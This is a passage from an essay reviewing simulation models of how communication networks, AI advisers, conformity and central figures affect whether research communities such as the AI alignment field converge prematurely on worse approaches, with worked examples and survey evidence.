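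Or suppose the leader has already found three yeses, and a team with three noes asks for advice. It receives two yeses, which would lower its score to 0.47 because the team still wouldn't be looking for a specific danger. The team rejects the advice, wasting a round it could have spent exploring.

Randomised advice makes researchers less likely to end up on the same peak, because they receive different suggestions. But advice from another top performer may be just as unsuitable for someone whose other decisions are different.

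A personalised adviser takes those other decisions into account. It wouldn't change either answer for the team with two yeses, since that would make things worse, and the team could then discover the third yes. It still couldn't help a team with three noes, because no single change is an improvement there. Fazelpour and colleagues also tested an adviser that copies all ten answers from whichever colleague's answers would suit the researcher best, to check that the benefit came from suiting the advice to her and not just from making small changes. This adviser also did much better than the uniform one.

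Uniform advice worked out worse for communities whose members could do more on their own. All communities gained at first. Those whose members could change only five decisions by themselves kept a small part of the gain, while those whose members could change 15 often ended up worse off than if they had never used AI. Alignment researchers at the leading companies are probably closer to the second group.

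### The adviser as a link

Fazelpour and colleagues describe the uniform adviser as social learning that is "global in reach but partial in scope". If researchers copy a contact in 10% of rounds and consult the adviser in half of the rest, then in an average round 10 out of every 100 researchers look at their contacts, while 45 receive the answers of one leading researcher, whom most of them have never met. For the decisions that the adviser covers, this resembles Bala and Goyal's royal family, except that the family has only one member, who is whichever researcher is doing best at the time.

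A map of who talks to whom would not show these connections. If alignment researchers stopped reading one another's work but kept asking the same AI model how to design their experiments, their methods could still converge, and they might not notice that they were taking advice. Messeri and Crockett, whose work on AI in science prompted the simulations, point out that a tool's developers build assumptions into it, for instance about which sources to consult and how to rank results. Researchers who rely on the same tool may believe they are exploring widely while all searching the same small area.

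Real AI models differ from the simulated advisers in ways that could make premature consensus either less or more likely. Their advice is partly tailored to what a researcher tells them about her project, but much of what matters in research is tacit and never gets into the question. Real models also have no list of current scores from which to pick the best approach. They learn largely from text that people wrote, so they may recommend approaches that are popular or well documented over those that work best.

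### How well this fits alignment research

Landscape models capture some features of choosing a research agenda that the bandit model leaves out, because the bandit model has no nearby options or partial changes. Agendas have parts, and researchers can borrow one part without taking the rest. For example, two interpretability groups might use the same tools to look for different things, and a group that studies debate between AI systems might borrow another group's tests. The parts also depend on each other, so a method that works well in one agenda may be useless in another.

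But everyone in these simulations knows exactly how good an approach is. Alignment researchers can often measure how well a method works on today's models, but they most want to know whether it will work on more capable ones. If they can't observe that, they have to choose what to copy based on visible signs, such as a good benchmark result or a well-received post. They might then abandon a good approach for a worse one, which never happens when people adopt only real improvements. Fazelpour and colleagues make a similar point about AI advice. In their simulations, bad advice wastes one round, whereas real researchers may follow it for a long time before they notice the harm.

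Landscape models also share the assumption that people agree on which approaches are better, as *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* notes. Someone who works on agent foundations and someone who builds evaluations may not agree on what would count as progress. This disagreement could protect diversity, since people rarely copy work they don't rate highly, but it could also keep them from adopting a better approach.

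Finally, a community does best in these simulations when everyone reaches the same high peak. Alignment may need several agendas at once, with one group finding out whether a model has hidden goals and another working out how to remove them. In that case, it would be a mistake for everyone to join the best agenda, even if they had identified it correctly.

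## The case against reducing communication

The cycle beat the complete network at every success rate Zollman tried, and he took this to hold generally. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran his simulations over a much wider range of settings and found that the two networks did equally well in most of them. Their communities had between 4 and 100 researchers, who made between one and several thousand trials per round. The better option's success rate ranged from 0.501, the value used in Zollman's main results, to 0.7, while the established option's rate was 0.5.

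With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the Zollman effect was under two percentage points at a success rate of 0.51 and zero at rates of 0.525 and above.

In this model, cutting links helps most when settling on the wrong option does the least harm. The benefit is clearest when the better option has a success rate of 0.501. At that rate, a community that settles on the wrong option loses one success in every thousand tries.

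### How often bad luck reaches everyone

A rough calculation, which does not appear in Rosenstock and colleagues' paper, suggests why the effect vanishes so quickly. Suppose the better option succeeds at a rate of 0.5 + e and researchers see a batch of n trials of it. Only the surplus of successes over failures affects their credences, so the batch misleads them if fewer than half the trials succeed. The number of successes averages n/2 + en, with a standard deviation of about √n/2. Half is therefore 2e√n standard deviations below the average, which gives

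$$P(\text{misleading batch}) \approx \Phi(-2e\sqrt{n})$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below a given value. If each researcher makes 1,000 trials, the chances are as follows:

| Success rate of the better option | One researcher's results | Results of three people (what each member of a cycle sees) | Results of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
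| 0.501 | 47% | 46% | 42% |
| 0.51 | 26% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.525 | 6% | 0.3% | Less than one in a million |

Zollman's argument for fewer links depends on bad luck misleading the whole community at once. When the better option's success rate is 0.501, pooling ten people's results hardly makes this less likely. At 0.525, it practically never happens, and the people most likely to be misled are those who see only their own results.

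The calculation is crude because it assumes that all ten researchers are testing the new option and that a misleading batch always makes them give up. Only about half test it at the start, and with five testers, the 2% in the table becomes 8%. At 0.501, a typical misleading batch from ten testers would lower a credence of 0.6 only to about 0.53, so a confident researcher gives up only after a long unlucky stretch.

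The formula also fits what Rosenstock and colleagues found when they varied the number of trials in each batch. At a success rate of 0.51, the Zollman effect grew as the batches got smaller. If ten researchers run only ten trials each, their pooled results mislead them about 42% of the time, the same as with 1,000 trials each at a success rate of 0.501. Researchers needed about the same total data to settle on an answer whatever the batch size. Small batches did harm because researchers reconsidered more often, including after short runs of bad luck.

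### Larger communities

Rosenstock and colleagues also ran communities of 100 on a difficult problem, with a success rate of 0.501. The complete network reached the truth in 99.12% of runs and took about 20 rounds on average. The cycle always reached it, but took about 1,977 rounds. If a round lasted a month, the complete network would take less than two years and the cycle about 165.

A cycle of 100 people has only about 2% of the possible links, so this is an extreme comparison. A community that removed fewer links would lose less time. But no arrangement could improve on the complete network by more than the remaining 0.88 percentage points.

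The starting confidence of its most optimistic member limits how often a complete network can fail. Everyone in the network sees the same evidence, so the person who starts with the most confidence in the new option is the last to give it up. If her starting credence is c, her starting odds against the option are (1 − c)/c. If the option really is better, the average of her odds over all possible results stays the same from round to round, so the chance that they ever climb to 1, the point at which she gives up, is at most (1 − c)/c. For a starting credence of 0.99, that is one run in 99. This limit holds however similar the options are and however small the batches.

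When M researchers draw their starting credences at random between 0 and 1, this limit averages 1/(M − 1). That is 11% for ten people, 1% for a hundred and 0.1% for a thousand. The simulated failure rate of 0.88% is just below the average for a hundred people.

This protection depends on random starting credences, which make a larger community more likely to include somebody who is almost certain that the new option is better. If everyone had trained with the same mentors and started with a credence between 0.5 and 0.69, the limit would stay at 45% no matter how many people joined. More people would still help by enlarging the pooled batches, but the community could no longer count on having one stubborn optimist. The critics' argument from size is therefore weaker for a field whose members start with similar opinions.

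### Researchers who keep exploring

In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) model eight researchers who choose between an option that always pays nothing and a riskier one whose payoff averages 1, with a standard deviation of 9. Each researcher usually picks whichever option has paid best in the results she has seen, but tries the other with probability ε. The cycle, in which each researcher sees only her own results and those of two neighbors, earned more on average when ε was low. The complete network, in which everyone sees all the results, earned more when ε was high.

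Suppose bad luck has led all eight to favour the worse option. If ε is 0.05, the chance that at least one of them tries the better option in the next round is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If ε is 0.35, the chance is about 97%. At this higher rate, new evidence about the better option arrives in almost every round, so the community can't stay stuck for long. Extra links help it recover because everyone sees the evidence immediately, whereas in a cycle only three people see each result.

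Rosenstock and colleagues reran this model too. The advantages of the cycle and of the complete network both shrank when the better option had a higher or less variable payoff. The choice of network mattered little once people could easily tell which option was better.

Defenders of open communication can't assume that scientists will explore enough on their own. Kummerfeld and Zollman argue that they often don't, and that "actively encouraging unpopular, risky science" would sometimes improve results. Communication may contribute to the problem. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, in *Experimentation in Networks*, study people who look ahead and would rather let others do the experimenting. In a complete network, the whole group experiments only as much as one person would alone. If a lone researcher would give up after twelve months without a breakthrough, twelve researchers who shared everything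 would each give up after one month. In a line, where news passes from neighbour to neighbour, the group eventually learns the truth, but slowly. Dense links therefore make exploration more useful to the community but give each member less reason to do it.

### Biased participants

A community may also include someone who isn't trying to find the truth. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, Holman and Bruner (2015) add a participant whose view no evidence can change, and find that one such person can keep honest researchers from ever converging on the truth. Rosenstock and colleagues report that better-connected communities did better in Holman and Bruner's simulations.

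More links between researchers can dilute a biased report. Suppose a new drug succeeds 55% of the time, but a researcher with a stake in the old drug reports a success rate of 35%. In a cycle, where each researcher sees only her own results and those of two neighbours, an honest researcher next to the biased one averages two honest results with the biased one. If all three report equally many trials, the average is 48%, which counts against the new drug. In a complete network of ten, where the other nine report honestly, the average is 53%, which counts in its favour.

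However, links are a risk if few honest people are testing the drug. With three honest testers, the average is exactly 50%. With only two, the biased reports would mislead everyone in the complete network. Holman and Bruner also consider letting researchers choose whom to trust. This also removes links, but only to people whose results look unreliable, which is very different from asking everyone to share less.

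### Exchanging arguments

Borg, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Theory-Choice, Transient Diversity and the Efficiency of Scientific Inquiry*, simulate a community whose main activity is mutual criticism, which the bandit model leaves out. Their simulation has three rival theories, each made up of 85 arguments, and an argument for one theory can attack an argument for another. A further argument for the attacked theory can defend it by attacking the attacker. The best theory can be defended against every attack, but researchers have to discover this by exploring.

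A researcher who has read only some of the relevant studies can misjudge a theory, and she needs to read more to correct the mistake. For example, if one study supports a theory, a second finds a flaw in the first, and a third shows that the flaw made no difference, someone who has read only the first two will think worse of the theory than she should. Someone who has read only the first study of a rival theory may miss an objection to it that nobody can answer.

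Borg and colleagues simulated researchers working in groups of five, with a representative of each group exchanging recent findings with other groups. They linked the groups in a cycle, a wheel or a complete network. Groups in the complete network generally found the best theory more often and sooner, on both easier and harder problems.

Some of this advantage arises because researchers in the model share only their recent findings, so a group that misses an argument may never hear it. Missing a batch of results matters much less in Zollman's model, because the next batch will be just as representative of the option being tested. Each run also ends when the researchers have fully explored one of the theories, so a sparse network that would have reached the right answer later counts as a failure.

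How researchers judged theories also made a large difference. Those who preferred the theory with the most successfully defended arguments did worst in all three networks. Those who took unanswered objections into account did much better and changed theories more often. Greater diversity was associated with greater success only under some conditions. This is a problem for the broader idea that communities fail because they lose diversity too soon, an idea that Rosenstock and colleagues had considered one of the more dependable lessons of network models.

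### Overturning an accepted view

Dense communication might also help a community abandon a mistaken consensus after it has formed. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, study this with people who decide one after another, as in an information cascade. The last person always sees everyone else's choice, while the earlier people either all decide without seeing any other choices or each see all the choices made before their own.

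Suppose three people each have a private signal that is right 90% of the time, and the third sees the first two's choices before deciding. If the first two decide independently, the third person's chance of being right is about 97%. If the second sees the first's choice, that chance falls to about 94%, because the second person's choice no longer always reveals her signal.

More communication can help when some people receive much stronger evidence than others. Suppose ten people in a row have chosen the same option and the eleventh chooses the other. Those who saw the whole sequence can infer that she had very strong evidence and change their minds too. If everyone had chosen independently, her choice would have looked like any other. Noguchi and colleagues find that complete networks do better when very strong evidence is fairly common and ordinary evidence is unreliable.

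As with any cascade, the problem disappears if people publish their evidence along with their choices. The last person would then have the same information under either arrangement.

*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) looks at a change of theory more directly, by simulating 24 scientists who compare two explanations of combustion. The phlogiston theory held that burning releases a substance, so burnt material should get lighter, while the oxygen theory allows it to get heavier. For the first 80 rounds, the evidence favours phlogiston. It then changes to favour oxygen, but only four scientists still see it clearly. For the other 20, evidence about weight and gas counts for a hundredth as much.

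The twenty poorly informed scientists came round to oxygen faster in the complete network and the wheel than in a network of two tight groups. In the ring they were still coming round when the simulation ended after 600 rounds. But density alone can't explain this order:

| Network of 24 | Links | Density | Spread of the new theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 276 | 1.00 | Faster |
| Wheel | 46 | 0.17 | Faster |
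| Groups of four and twenty, with seven links between them | 203 | 0.74 | Slower |
| Ring | 24 | 0.09 | Still under way at the end |

The two groups had more than four times as many links as the wheel, but the change spread more slowly between them than through the wheel. All four well-informed scientists were in the small group, which had only seven links to the other twenty scientists. In the wheel, the hub was one of the well-informed scientists, and everyone could hear from her directly. A badly informed hub might have slowed the change.

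The effect of communication also depended on what the scientists shared. Hallgren and colleagues let them share how strongly they favoured each theory, what they expected to observe if a given theory were true, or both. In a complete network, poorly informed scientists changed theory much faster when others shared which theory they favoured. Sharing only expectations made them change even more slowly than sharing nothing did.

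The simulated scientists can't get stuck the way those in Zollman's model can, because they don't choose their experiments. They keep receiving evidence for oxygen even while they all believe in phlogiston. The simulation shows that communication links can speed up a change of theory once someone has good evidence for it, but it can't show whether a densely connected community would have stopped looking for that evidence.

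### The reply from defenders of sparse networks

Defenders of Zollman's argument can accept nearly all of this. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the Zollman effect reverse in their version of his simulations, and they say it may persist at levels too small for them to detect. The complete network is still faster, which matters because alignment researchers may have to act before a slower community would have found the answer.

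The models in which links help also leave out a condition that Zollman's argument needs. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, reviews this family of models and concludes that heavy communication could cause premature consensus if the problem is difficult, nothing else, such as stubbornness, keeps researchers working on several approaches, and people who work on one approach learn nothing about its rivals. Other conditions that nobody has identified yet may also be necessary. Kummerfeld and Zollman's more exploratory researchers keep testing the option they think is worse, and those in Borg and colleagues' model learn about rival theories as they defend their own.

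Critical discussion may not be enough by itself. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (Frey and Šešelja, 2020) changes several assumptions in Zollman's model. With criticism added, the complete network still did worse than the cycle, but it caught up when researchers were also cautious about abandoning their current theory. A field can therefore have lively public debate and still be at risk of premature consensus if its members change direction too readily.

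The best argument for reducing communication is that communities need help with difficult problems, since researchers will find a plainly better approach under almost any pattern of communication. The bandit model also makes difficult problems look less important than they may be, because e determines both how hard it is to tell the options apart and how much the choice matters. In real research, one approach might be far better than its rival even though the available experiments reveal very little about it, because they are slow or measure the wrong thing.

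Even in the bandit model, choosing between options that differ greatly can be hard if trials are scarce. Suppose a new approach succeeds 60% of the time, against 50% for the old one, and ten researchers each try it once. Together they will see more failures than successes about one time in six. If alignment experiments are this uninformative about the methods that matter most, the critics' results for large batches offer little reassurance.

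Rosenstock and colleagues accept that sparse networks could help when problems are difficult, but they find it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by letting each researcher see less of it. Researchers could instead wait for more data before giving up on an approach, or keep exploring approaches that look unpromising, while still using everything their colleagues had found.

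## The case that conformity does more harm than the number of links

Both sides of the argument about links assume that researchers work on whatever they believe to be best. People also like to do what their colleagues do. This conformity bias can keep a community on the worse option even when some members know from the evidence that the other is better.

Weatherall and O'Connor give an example from the early 1700s, when Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, an English aristocrat, came across variolation in Turkey. The procedure gave people a mild case of smallpox through a scratch and left them immune. Her physician, Charles Maitland, oversaw it for her son there and knew it worked. Back in England, where other physicians distrusted it, he hesitated to perform it in front of them.

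### Believing one thing and working on another

Weatherall and O'Connor start from the version of the bandit model in which researchers keep running tallies for both options. Suppose a researcher estimates the two success rates at E_A and E_B, and that in the last round a of her neighbours worked on A and b worked on B. She then values the options at

$$u_A = E_A + k(a-b), \qquad u_B = E_B + k(b-a)$$

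and works on whichever is higher. The number k is the strength of her wish to conform, and setting it to zero gives back the ordinary model. Subtracting one line from the other shows that she works on B only if

$$E_B - E_A > 2k(a-b)$$

If k = 0.1, a researcher in a ring may work on A even though she estimates its success rate at 0.50 and B's at 0.60. When both of her neighbours work on A, it is worth 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 to her and B is worth 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, so she chooses A. If everyone else in the ring is also working on A, nobody tests B and her estimate of it stays at 0.60 for good. In Zollman's simulations, a community gives up the better option only when every member thinks it is worse. With conformity, a community can give it up while some members still think it is better.

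In random networks of ten people choosing between options with success rates of 0.50 and 0.55, communities without conformity settled on the better option in 96% of runs. With conformity, at k = 0.1, all ten ended up working on the better option in 55% of runs and on the worse one in 44%. Only about 16% of runs ended with all ten both working on the same option and believing it was the best.

A group that ignored the evidence and cared only about matching would land on the better of two options half the time, so 55% is a poor result. The results get worse with more options, and alignment researchers have many more than two agendas to choose from. With k at 0.5, communities found the best of three options in 34% of runs, the best of four in 25% and the best of five in 19%, about the same as picking at random. Without conformity, they still found the best of five more than 88% of the time.

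These losses are far larger than the Zollman effect, which is usually a few percentage points at most. But a k of 0.1 is very strong conformity, because each extra neighbour on A raises the lead that B needs by 0.2, four times its true lead of 0.05. When Weatherall and O'Connor set k at 0.0005, nine neighbours on A raised the required lead by only 0.009, and communities did as well as they had with no conformity. Whether conformity does more harm than the number of links therefore depends on how strong it is, which we can't learn from the model. Conformity also did less damage when B had a bigger true lead.

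### Conformity in different networks

The decision rule also shows why the shape of the network starts to matter once people want to match each other. With k at 0.1 and ten people, B needs the following lead before someone will work on it:

| Position | Neighbours | Lead B needs if all neighbours work on A | Lead B needs if neighbours are as evenly split as possible, with any extra one on A |
|---|---|---|---|
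| Anyone in a cycle | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ring member in a wheel | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hub of a wheel | 9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Anyone in a complete network | 9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so a lead of 1.8 is impossible. The last person in a complete network who believes in B will never work on it alone, however good her evidence is.

The cycle does best because there is always someone at the border between a group working on A and a group working on B. She has one neighbour on each side, so the two pressures cancel and she follows the evidence. The group working on B then grows by one person, and the next person along is in the same position. In a wheel, the hub breaks this tie. A ring member at the border goes along with the hub unless her estimates differ by more than 0.2, and the hub is under pressure from all nine of the others. With k at 0.1, the cycle settled on the better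 option in 87% of runs and the wheel in 57%. With k at 0.0005, the networks differed little.

Weatherall and O'Connor found essentially the same results when they reran the model with the share of neighbours in place of the number and rescaled k. They ran this check because counting neighbours seems to bias the comparison against dense networks, where people have more neighbours and so feel more pressure.

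Sparse networks can split permanently. Suppose two clusters of five are joined by one link, and one cluster works on A while the other works on B. The person who links the A cluster to the other has four neighbours on A and one on B, so B needs a lead of 0.6 for her to switch. She sees her contact's results every round and eventually knows that B is better by 0.05, but she stays on A. She doesn't pass the results on, so her four colleagues never learn that B is better. Without conformity she would have switched, and her own results would have persuaded the others to follow. When conformity was strong enough, this kind of stable disagreement appeared in 25% to 50% of runs.

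Extra links would help here, because if she had four contacts in the other cluster, the two sides would balance and she would follow the evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor found something similar in communities of fifty made up of loosely joined cliques, where fewer links per person meant more splits. A field of company teams and close research groups is more like these cliques than like a ring, so removing links could leave each group more firmly attached to its own approach.

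Conformity sometimes helps in the model. In a cycle, it sometimes cut the time a community took to adopt the better option by a quarter or more, because once one person switched, their neighbours followed sooner than the results alone would have persuaded them to. Accuracy hardly changed. Weatherall and O'Connor also let researchers sometimes ignore their colleagues and act purely on their beliefs. This had almost no effect when it was rare, but it freed communities that were stuck when it was frequent. In the complete network, strong conformity combined with this experimentation even improved the outcome, because it stopped everyone from agreeing too quickly.

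### When people share opinions

Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, study people who state opinions and keep their evidence to themselves. In each turn, one person receives some private evidence about which of two claims is true and then publicly declares for one of them. She values declaring for a claim x at

$$U(x) = \alpha P(x) + (1-\alpha)N(x)$$

where P(x) is how probable she thinks x is, N(x) is the share of her neighbours who have declared for it, and α is the weight she gives to honesty. Suppose α is 0.4 and she is 80% sure of a claim that all her neighbours reject. Declaring for it is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and declaring against it is worth 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.68, so she sides with her neighbours. If they were evenly divided, the same sums would give 0.62 and 0.38, and she would say what she believes.

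In Mohseni and Williams's model, everyone hears every declaration, whichever network they are in, and the links determine only whom each person wants to match. Without conformity, the network would make no difference, so the network effect they find can't be caused by misleading evidence spreading too fast.

The listeners know about the pressure to conform and allow for it. They learn little when someone agrees with all her neighbours and a great deal when she contradicts them all, but the second seldom happens. On average, they learn most from people whose neighbours are evenly divided. Suppose 90% of a large community has declared for a claim and the rest against it. In a ring, about 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of people have one neighbour for the claim and one against, and can speak freely. In a complete network, everyone faces a majority of nine to one. In a star, nearly everyone has the hub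 as their only neighbour, so their neighbours can't be evenly divided.

Mohseni and Williams ran 10,000 simulations of 100 turns for each setting, with up to 20 people. The ring produced the most accurate beliefs, followed by the complete network and then the star. The complete network was the most informative only when opinion was close to evenly split, because everyone's neighbours were then divided too.

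In both models, a ring does better than a complete network among people who want to conform, and a hub does harm. Density can't explain both findings, because a star and a ring are almost equally sparse, yet the star does worst and the ring does best in Mohseni and Williams' simulations. The benefit comes from having contacts who disagree with each other, and having few contacts is only one way to get that.

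There may therefore be a remedy that doesn't restrict information. Researchers could keep reading everyone's results while caring about the approval of fewer people, or of people in different camps. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, links carry both evidence and pressure to conform, and they suggest separating the two in an extension. Mohseni and Williams themselves, however, tentatively recommend fewer links and less centralized networks.

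The two models differ in their long-run results. Mohseni and Williams prove that their communities always reach the truth eventually, provided that very strong evidence is possible and some people care enough about honesty. In their model, new evidence keeps arriving whatever people declare. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, researchers can stay wrong forever, because an option that nobody works on produces no evidence. A research agenda that nobody works on also produces no evidence.

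Matching others can also be useful when people have only opinions to go on. If three people are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time. Zollman has shown that, for this reason, following the majority of one's neighbours often makes a community more accurate. Weatherall and O'Connor reply that the benefit mostly disappears once people can see each other's evidence.

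### Evidence, deference and conformity

Suppose several members of a research group move from agent foundations to interpretability, and a colleague follows them. An observer who sees only the move can't tell why she made it. She may have been convinced by the interpretability results. She may have assumed that her colleagues knew something she didn't, as people do in an information cascade. Or she may have wanted to work on what they were working on.

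These motives would lead her to act differently if she learned that her colleagues had chosen by tossing a coin. If she had moved because of the results, the news would make no difference. If she had deferred to her colleagues' judgment, she would no longer have that reason for moving and might go back. If she wanted to match them, she would stay, because they are still working on interpretability. Publishing everyone's reasons corrects a cascade, but it would do little to change a conformist's choice, because she may already agree with the reasons for going back.

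Formal models can separate deference from conformity. *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity* (Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner, 2014) models people who average the opinions they hear, which is a form of deference, and who may also misstate their own opinions to fit in. In the model, the more someone conforms, the less she influences what the group ends up believing.

In real cases, it is much harder to tell whether conformity is the cause. Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna, found in 1847 that far fewer of his patients died of childbed fever once student doctors washed their hands, and his peers rejected the practice. Conformity may explain this, but Weatherall and O'Connor accept that the other doctors may have been very confident in their existing theories of disease, or have distrusted Semmelweis as a source.

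People can't always tell when they are deferring to others. In the discussion of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post about forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, one commenter warned that people who think a technical argument has persuaded them are often deferring to whoever made it. Another admitted doing this many times.

### What surveys of the field show

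The most relevant survey is from 2024. AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself, asked about 125 alignment researchers for their own views and then asked them to predict the community's answers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* shows that the researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and much less so about theoretical work, and that they predicted this ranking accurately. They also tended to think that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches poorly.

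People could conform to a ranking that everybody knows. But researchers who had all read the same promising results would also agree, and know that they agreed. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

On some other questions the researchers misjudged their colleagues. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought that the community did. They also predicted that the community would see alignment research and progress in AI capabilities as incompatible, when most respondents did not. If people adopted what they took to be the majority view, these gaps should have closed. This is modest evidence against strong conformity of opinion, at least in an anonymised survey. It is less informative about conformity in the choice of projects, which Weatherall and O'Connor model. Colleagues can see one another's projects more easily than their opinions.

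*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* surveyed a panel of 14 alignment researchers and then forum readers. It likewise found that people had very different impressions of where the community stood, which makes it difficult for them to conform to the majority view.

The evidence for deference is more direct. *Deference on AI timelines* asked 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, a similar site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their resources, whom they deferred to most about when advanced AI would arrive. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster, each at least twice as common as any other. Respondents volunteered, so they may not be typical, and each decided what counted as an independent view. One reader suspected that some had claimed independence because it sounds good. The survey shows a good deal of deference, but on forecasts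 rather than research agendas, and people can defer to a forecaster without wanting to fit in.

The only evidence of conformity itself is testimony. In their written answers to AE Studio's survey, some researchers described the field as small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few people. AE Studio summarised the answers with a language model and then selected the points it considered most important, so its summary doesn't show how common the complaint is. The same survey found that most respondents were under 30 and that men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. *Diversity, Trust and Conformity*, by Fazelpour and Steel, finds in simulations that a demographically mixed group can sometimes do better because its members conform less, even when its diversity brings no extra knowledge. Together, these findings make conformity in alignment research more plausible and worth looking for,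 but they don't show that it exists.

### What forum voting rewards

Readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum can cast two votes on a comment, one on whether it is a worthwhile contribution and one on whether they agree with it. Only the first counts towards karma, the score that reflects a user's standing. The sites separated the votes so that people could reward a good comment they disagreed with.

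On the EA Forum, comments with high agreement scores tend to have high karma, even though readers vote on the two separately. Readers may be overrating comments they agree with, but true comments are also both more useful and more likely to win agreement, so the two scores would rise together even if every reader voted fairly. To test for bias, researchers could hide the agreement score from a random half of readers, or have people rate the same argument with its conclusion reversed.

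Dissenting posts can also do very well. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists an EA Forum post that questions how far people should defer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI-risk writer known for his high estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The post has 291 karma and 194 comments, so the community does not punish all disagreement with its leading figures. However, the post was tagged for a contest that invited criticism, and one example can't show how dissenting posts usually fare. Some users report that well-argued criticism of Yudkowsky earns upvotes, while others report that truly unpopular positions do not. Vote counts also exclude arguments that people decided not to post.

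## The case that central figures matter more than the number of links

Even people who don't want to fit in take other people's opinions into account, and they hear some opinions far more often than others. If a whole field listens to the same few people, it may adopt their mistakes, no matter how many links everyone else has.

### Averaging opinions

The standard model of this process is DeGroot averaging, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who described it in 1974. Everyone starts with an opinion in the form of a number, such as the probability that an agenda will succeed. In each round, people replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, usually including their own. Nobody gets any new evidence after the start. If T_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j's opinion, then person i's opinion in round t is

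$$p_i(t)=\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t-1)$$

If everyone can hear from everyone else, at least indirectly, and somebody gives some weight to her own opinion, the group converges on a single number. This number is the average of people's initial opinions, weighted by each person's influence.

When links run both ways and people weigh their own opinion and each contact's equally, a person's influence is proportional to the number of opinions she averages, including her own. In a star of ten people, the hub averages ten opinions and each of the others averages two, for a total of 10 + 9 × 2 = 28. The hub's first opinion therefore gets a weight of 10/28, or about 36%, and each other person's gets about 7%. In a cycle or a complete network of ten people, each person's first opinion gets 10%.

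Suppose the right answer is 100. The hub starts at 150 and the other nine start at 100. In the first round, the hub averages all ten opinions and comes down to 105, but the others each move halfway towards her original 150 and reach 125. In the second round, she hears 125 from all nine of them and goes back up to 123, because their opinions now include her original mistake. The group eventually settles at about 118, whereas a cycle or a complete network would have settled at 105.

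### When a large crowd is right

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when this process leads a large crowd to the truth. They assume that each person's first opinion is the truth plus an independent random error that is zero on average. The errors cancel out in a large crowd if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows.

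A star never meets this condition, because its hub always has more than a third of the influence. Applying Golub and Jackson's formula to 1,000 equally reliable people gives these results:

| 1,000 people arranged as | Density | Influence of the most influential person | The consensus is as accurate as an equal average of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 0.002 | 0.1% | 1,000 opinions |
| Star | 0.002 | 33% | 9 opinions |
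| Wheel | 0.004 | 20% | 25 opinions |
| Complete network | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 opinions |

The cycle and the star have almost the same number of links, yet nearly everything the star's members know is lost. The complete network has about 500 times as many links as the cycle but is equally accurate. It reaches agreement much sooner, but Golub and Jackson point out that speed and accuracy need not go together here. If everyone in a crowd listens only to one person, the crowd also agrees immediately, and it can be badly wrong.

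A person's influence depends on how much attention she receives relative to how much she gives. Suppose the other members of a star network each give the hub a weight of a and keep the rest for their own opinion, while the hub gives the others a combined weight of b. Her influence is then a/(a + b). If the others each give her a weight of only 1% in each round and she gives them 1% in total, she has half of all the influence, but if she gives them 99%, she has 1%.

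The size of a person's audience can therefore be a misleading measure of her influence, because it also matters who is in that audience. Golub and Jackson describe a line of people who each listen mostly to the person in front. If each person gives 90% weight to the person in front and 10% to the person behind, the person at the front of the line has about 89% of the influence, although only one other person hears her directly.

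### An experiment with guesses

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested the model on groups of 40 people recruited online. Participants guessed quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, and earned more for better guesses. After a first guess, they had two chances to revise it, each time after seeing their contacts' average guess. Thirteen groups used a network in which everyone had four contacts, and another thirteen used a star network with a randomly chosen person as the hub. Eight control groups revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

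The table shows how far the group's average guess was from the truth, in standard deviations of the first guesses:

| Groups | Error at first | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal networks | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Stars, when the hub's guess pulled towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Stars, when the hub's guess pulled away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Controls | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Communication improved the average guess in 12 of the 13 equal networks. In the star networks, it helped or harmed depending on the hub, with no reliable benefit overall. Even an inaccurate hub could help. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 90, a hub who guesses 120 is further off than the average but still pulls it in the right direction.

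The improvement in the equal networks is surprising, because averaging with equal weights should leave the group's average unchanged. Becker and colleagues found that people whose first guesses were more accurate changed them less than others who were equally far from their contacts' average. This gave them more influence, and the groups in which this tendency was stronger improved more. With equal numbers of links, the better guessers could still have more influence, whereas a star gives it to whoever happens to be in the middle.

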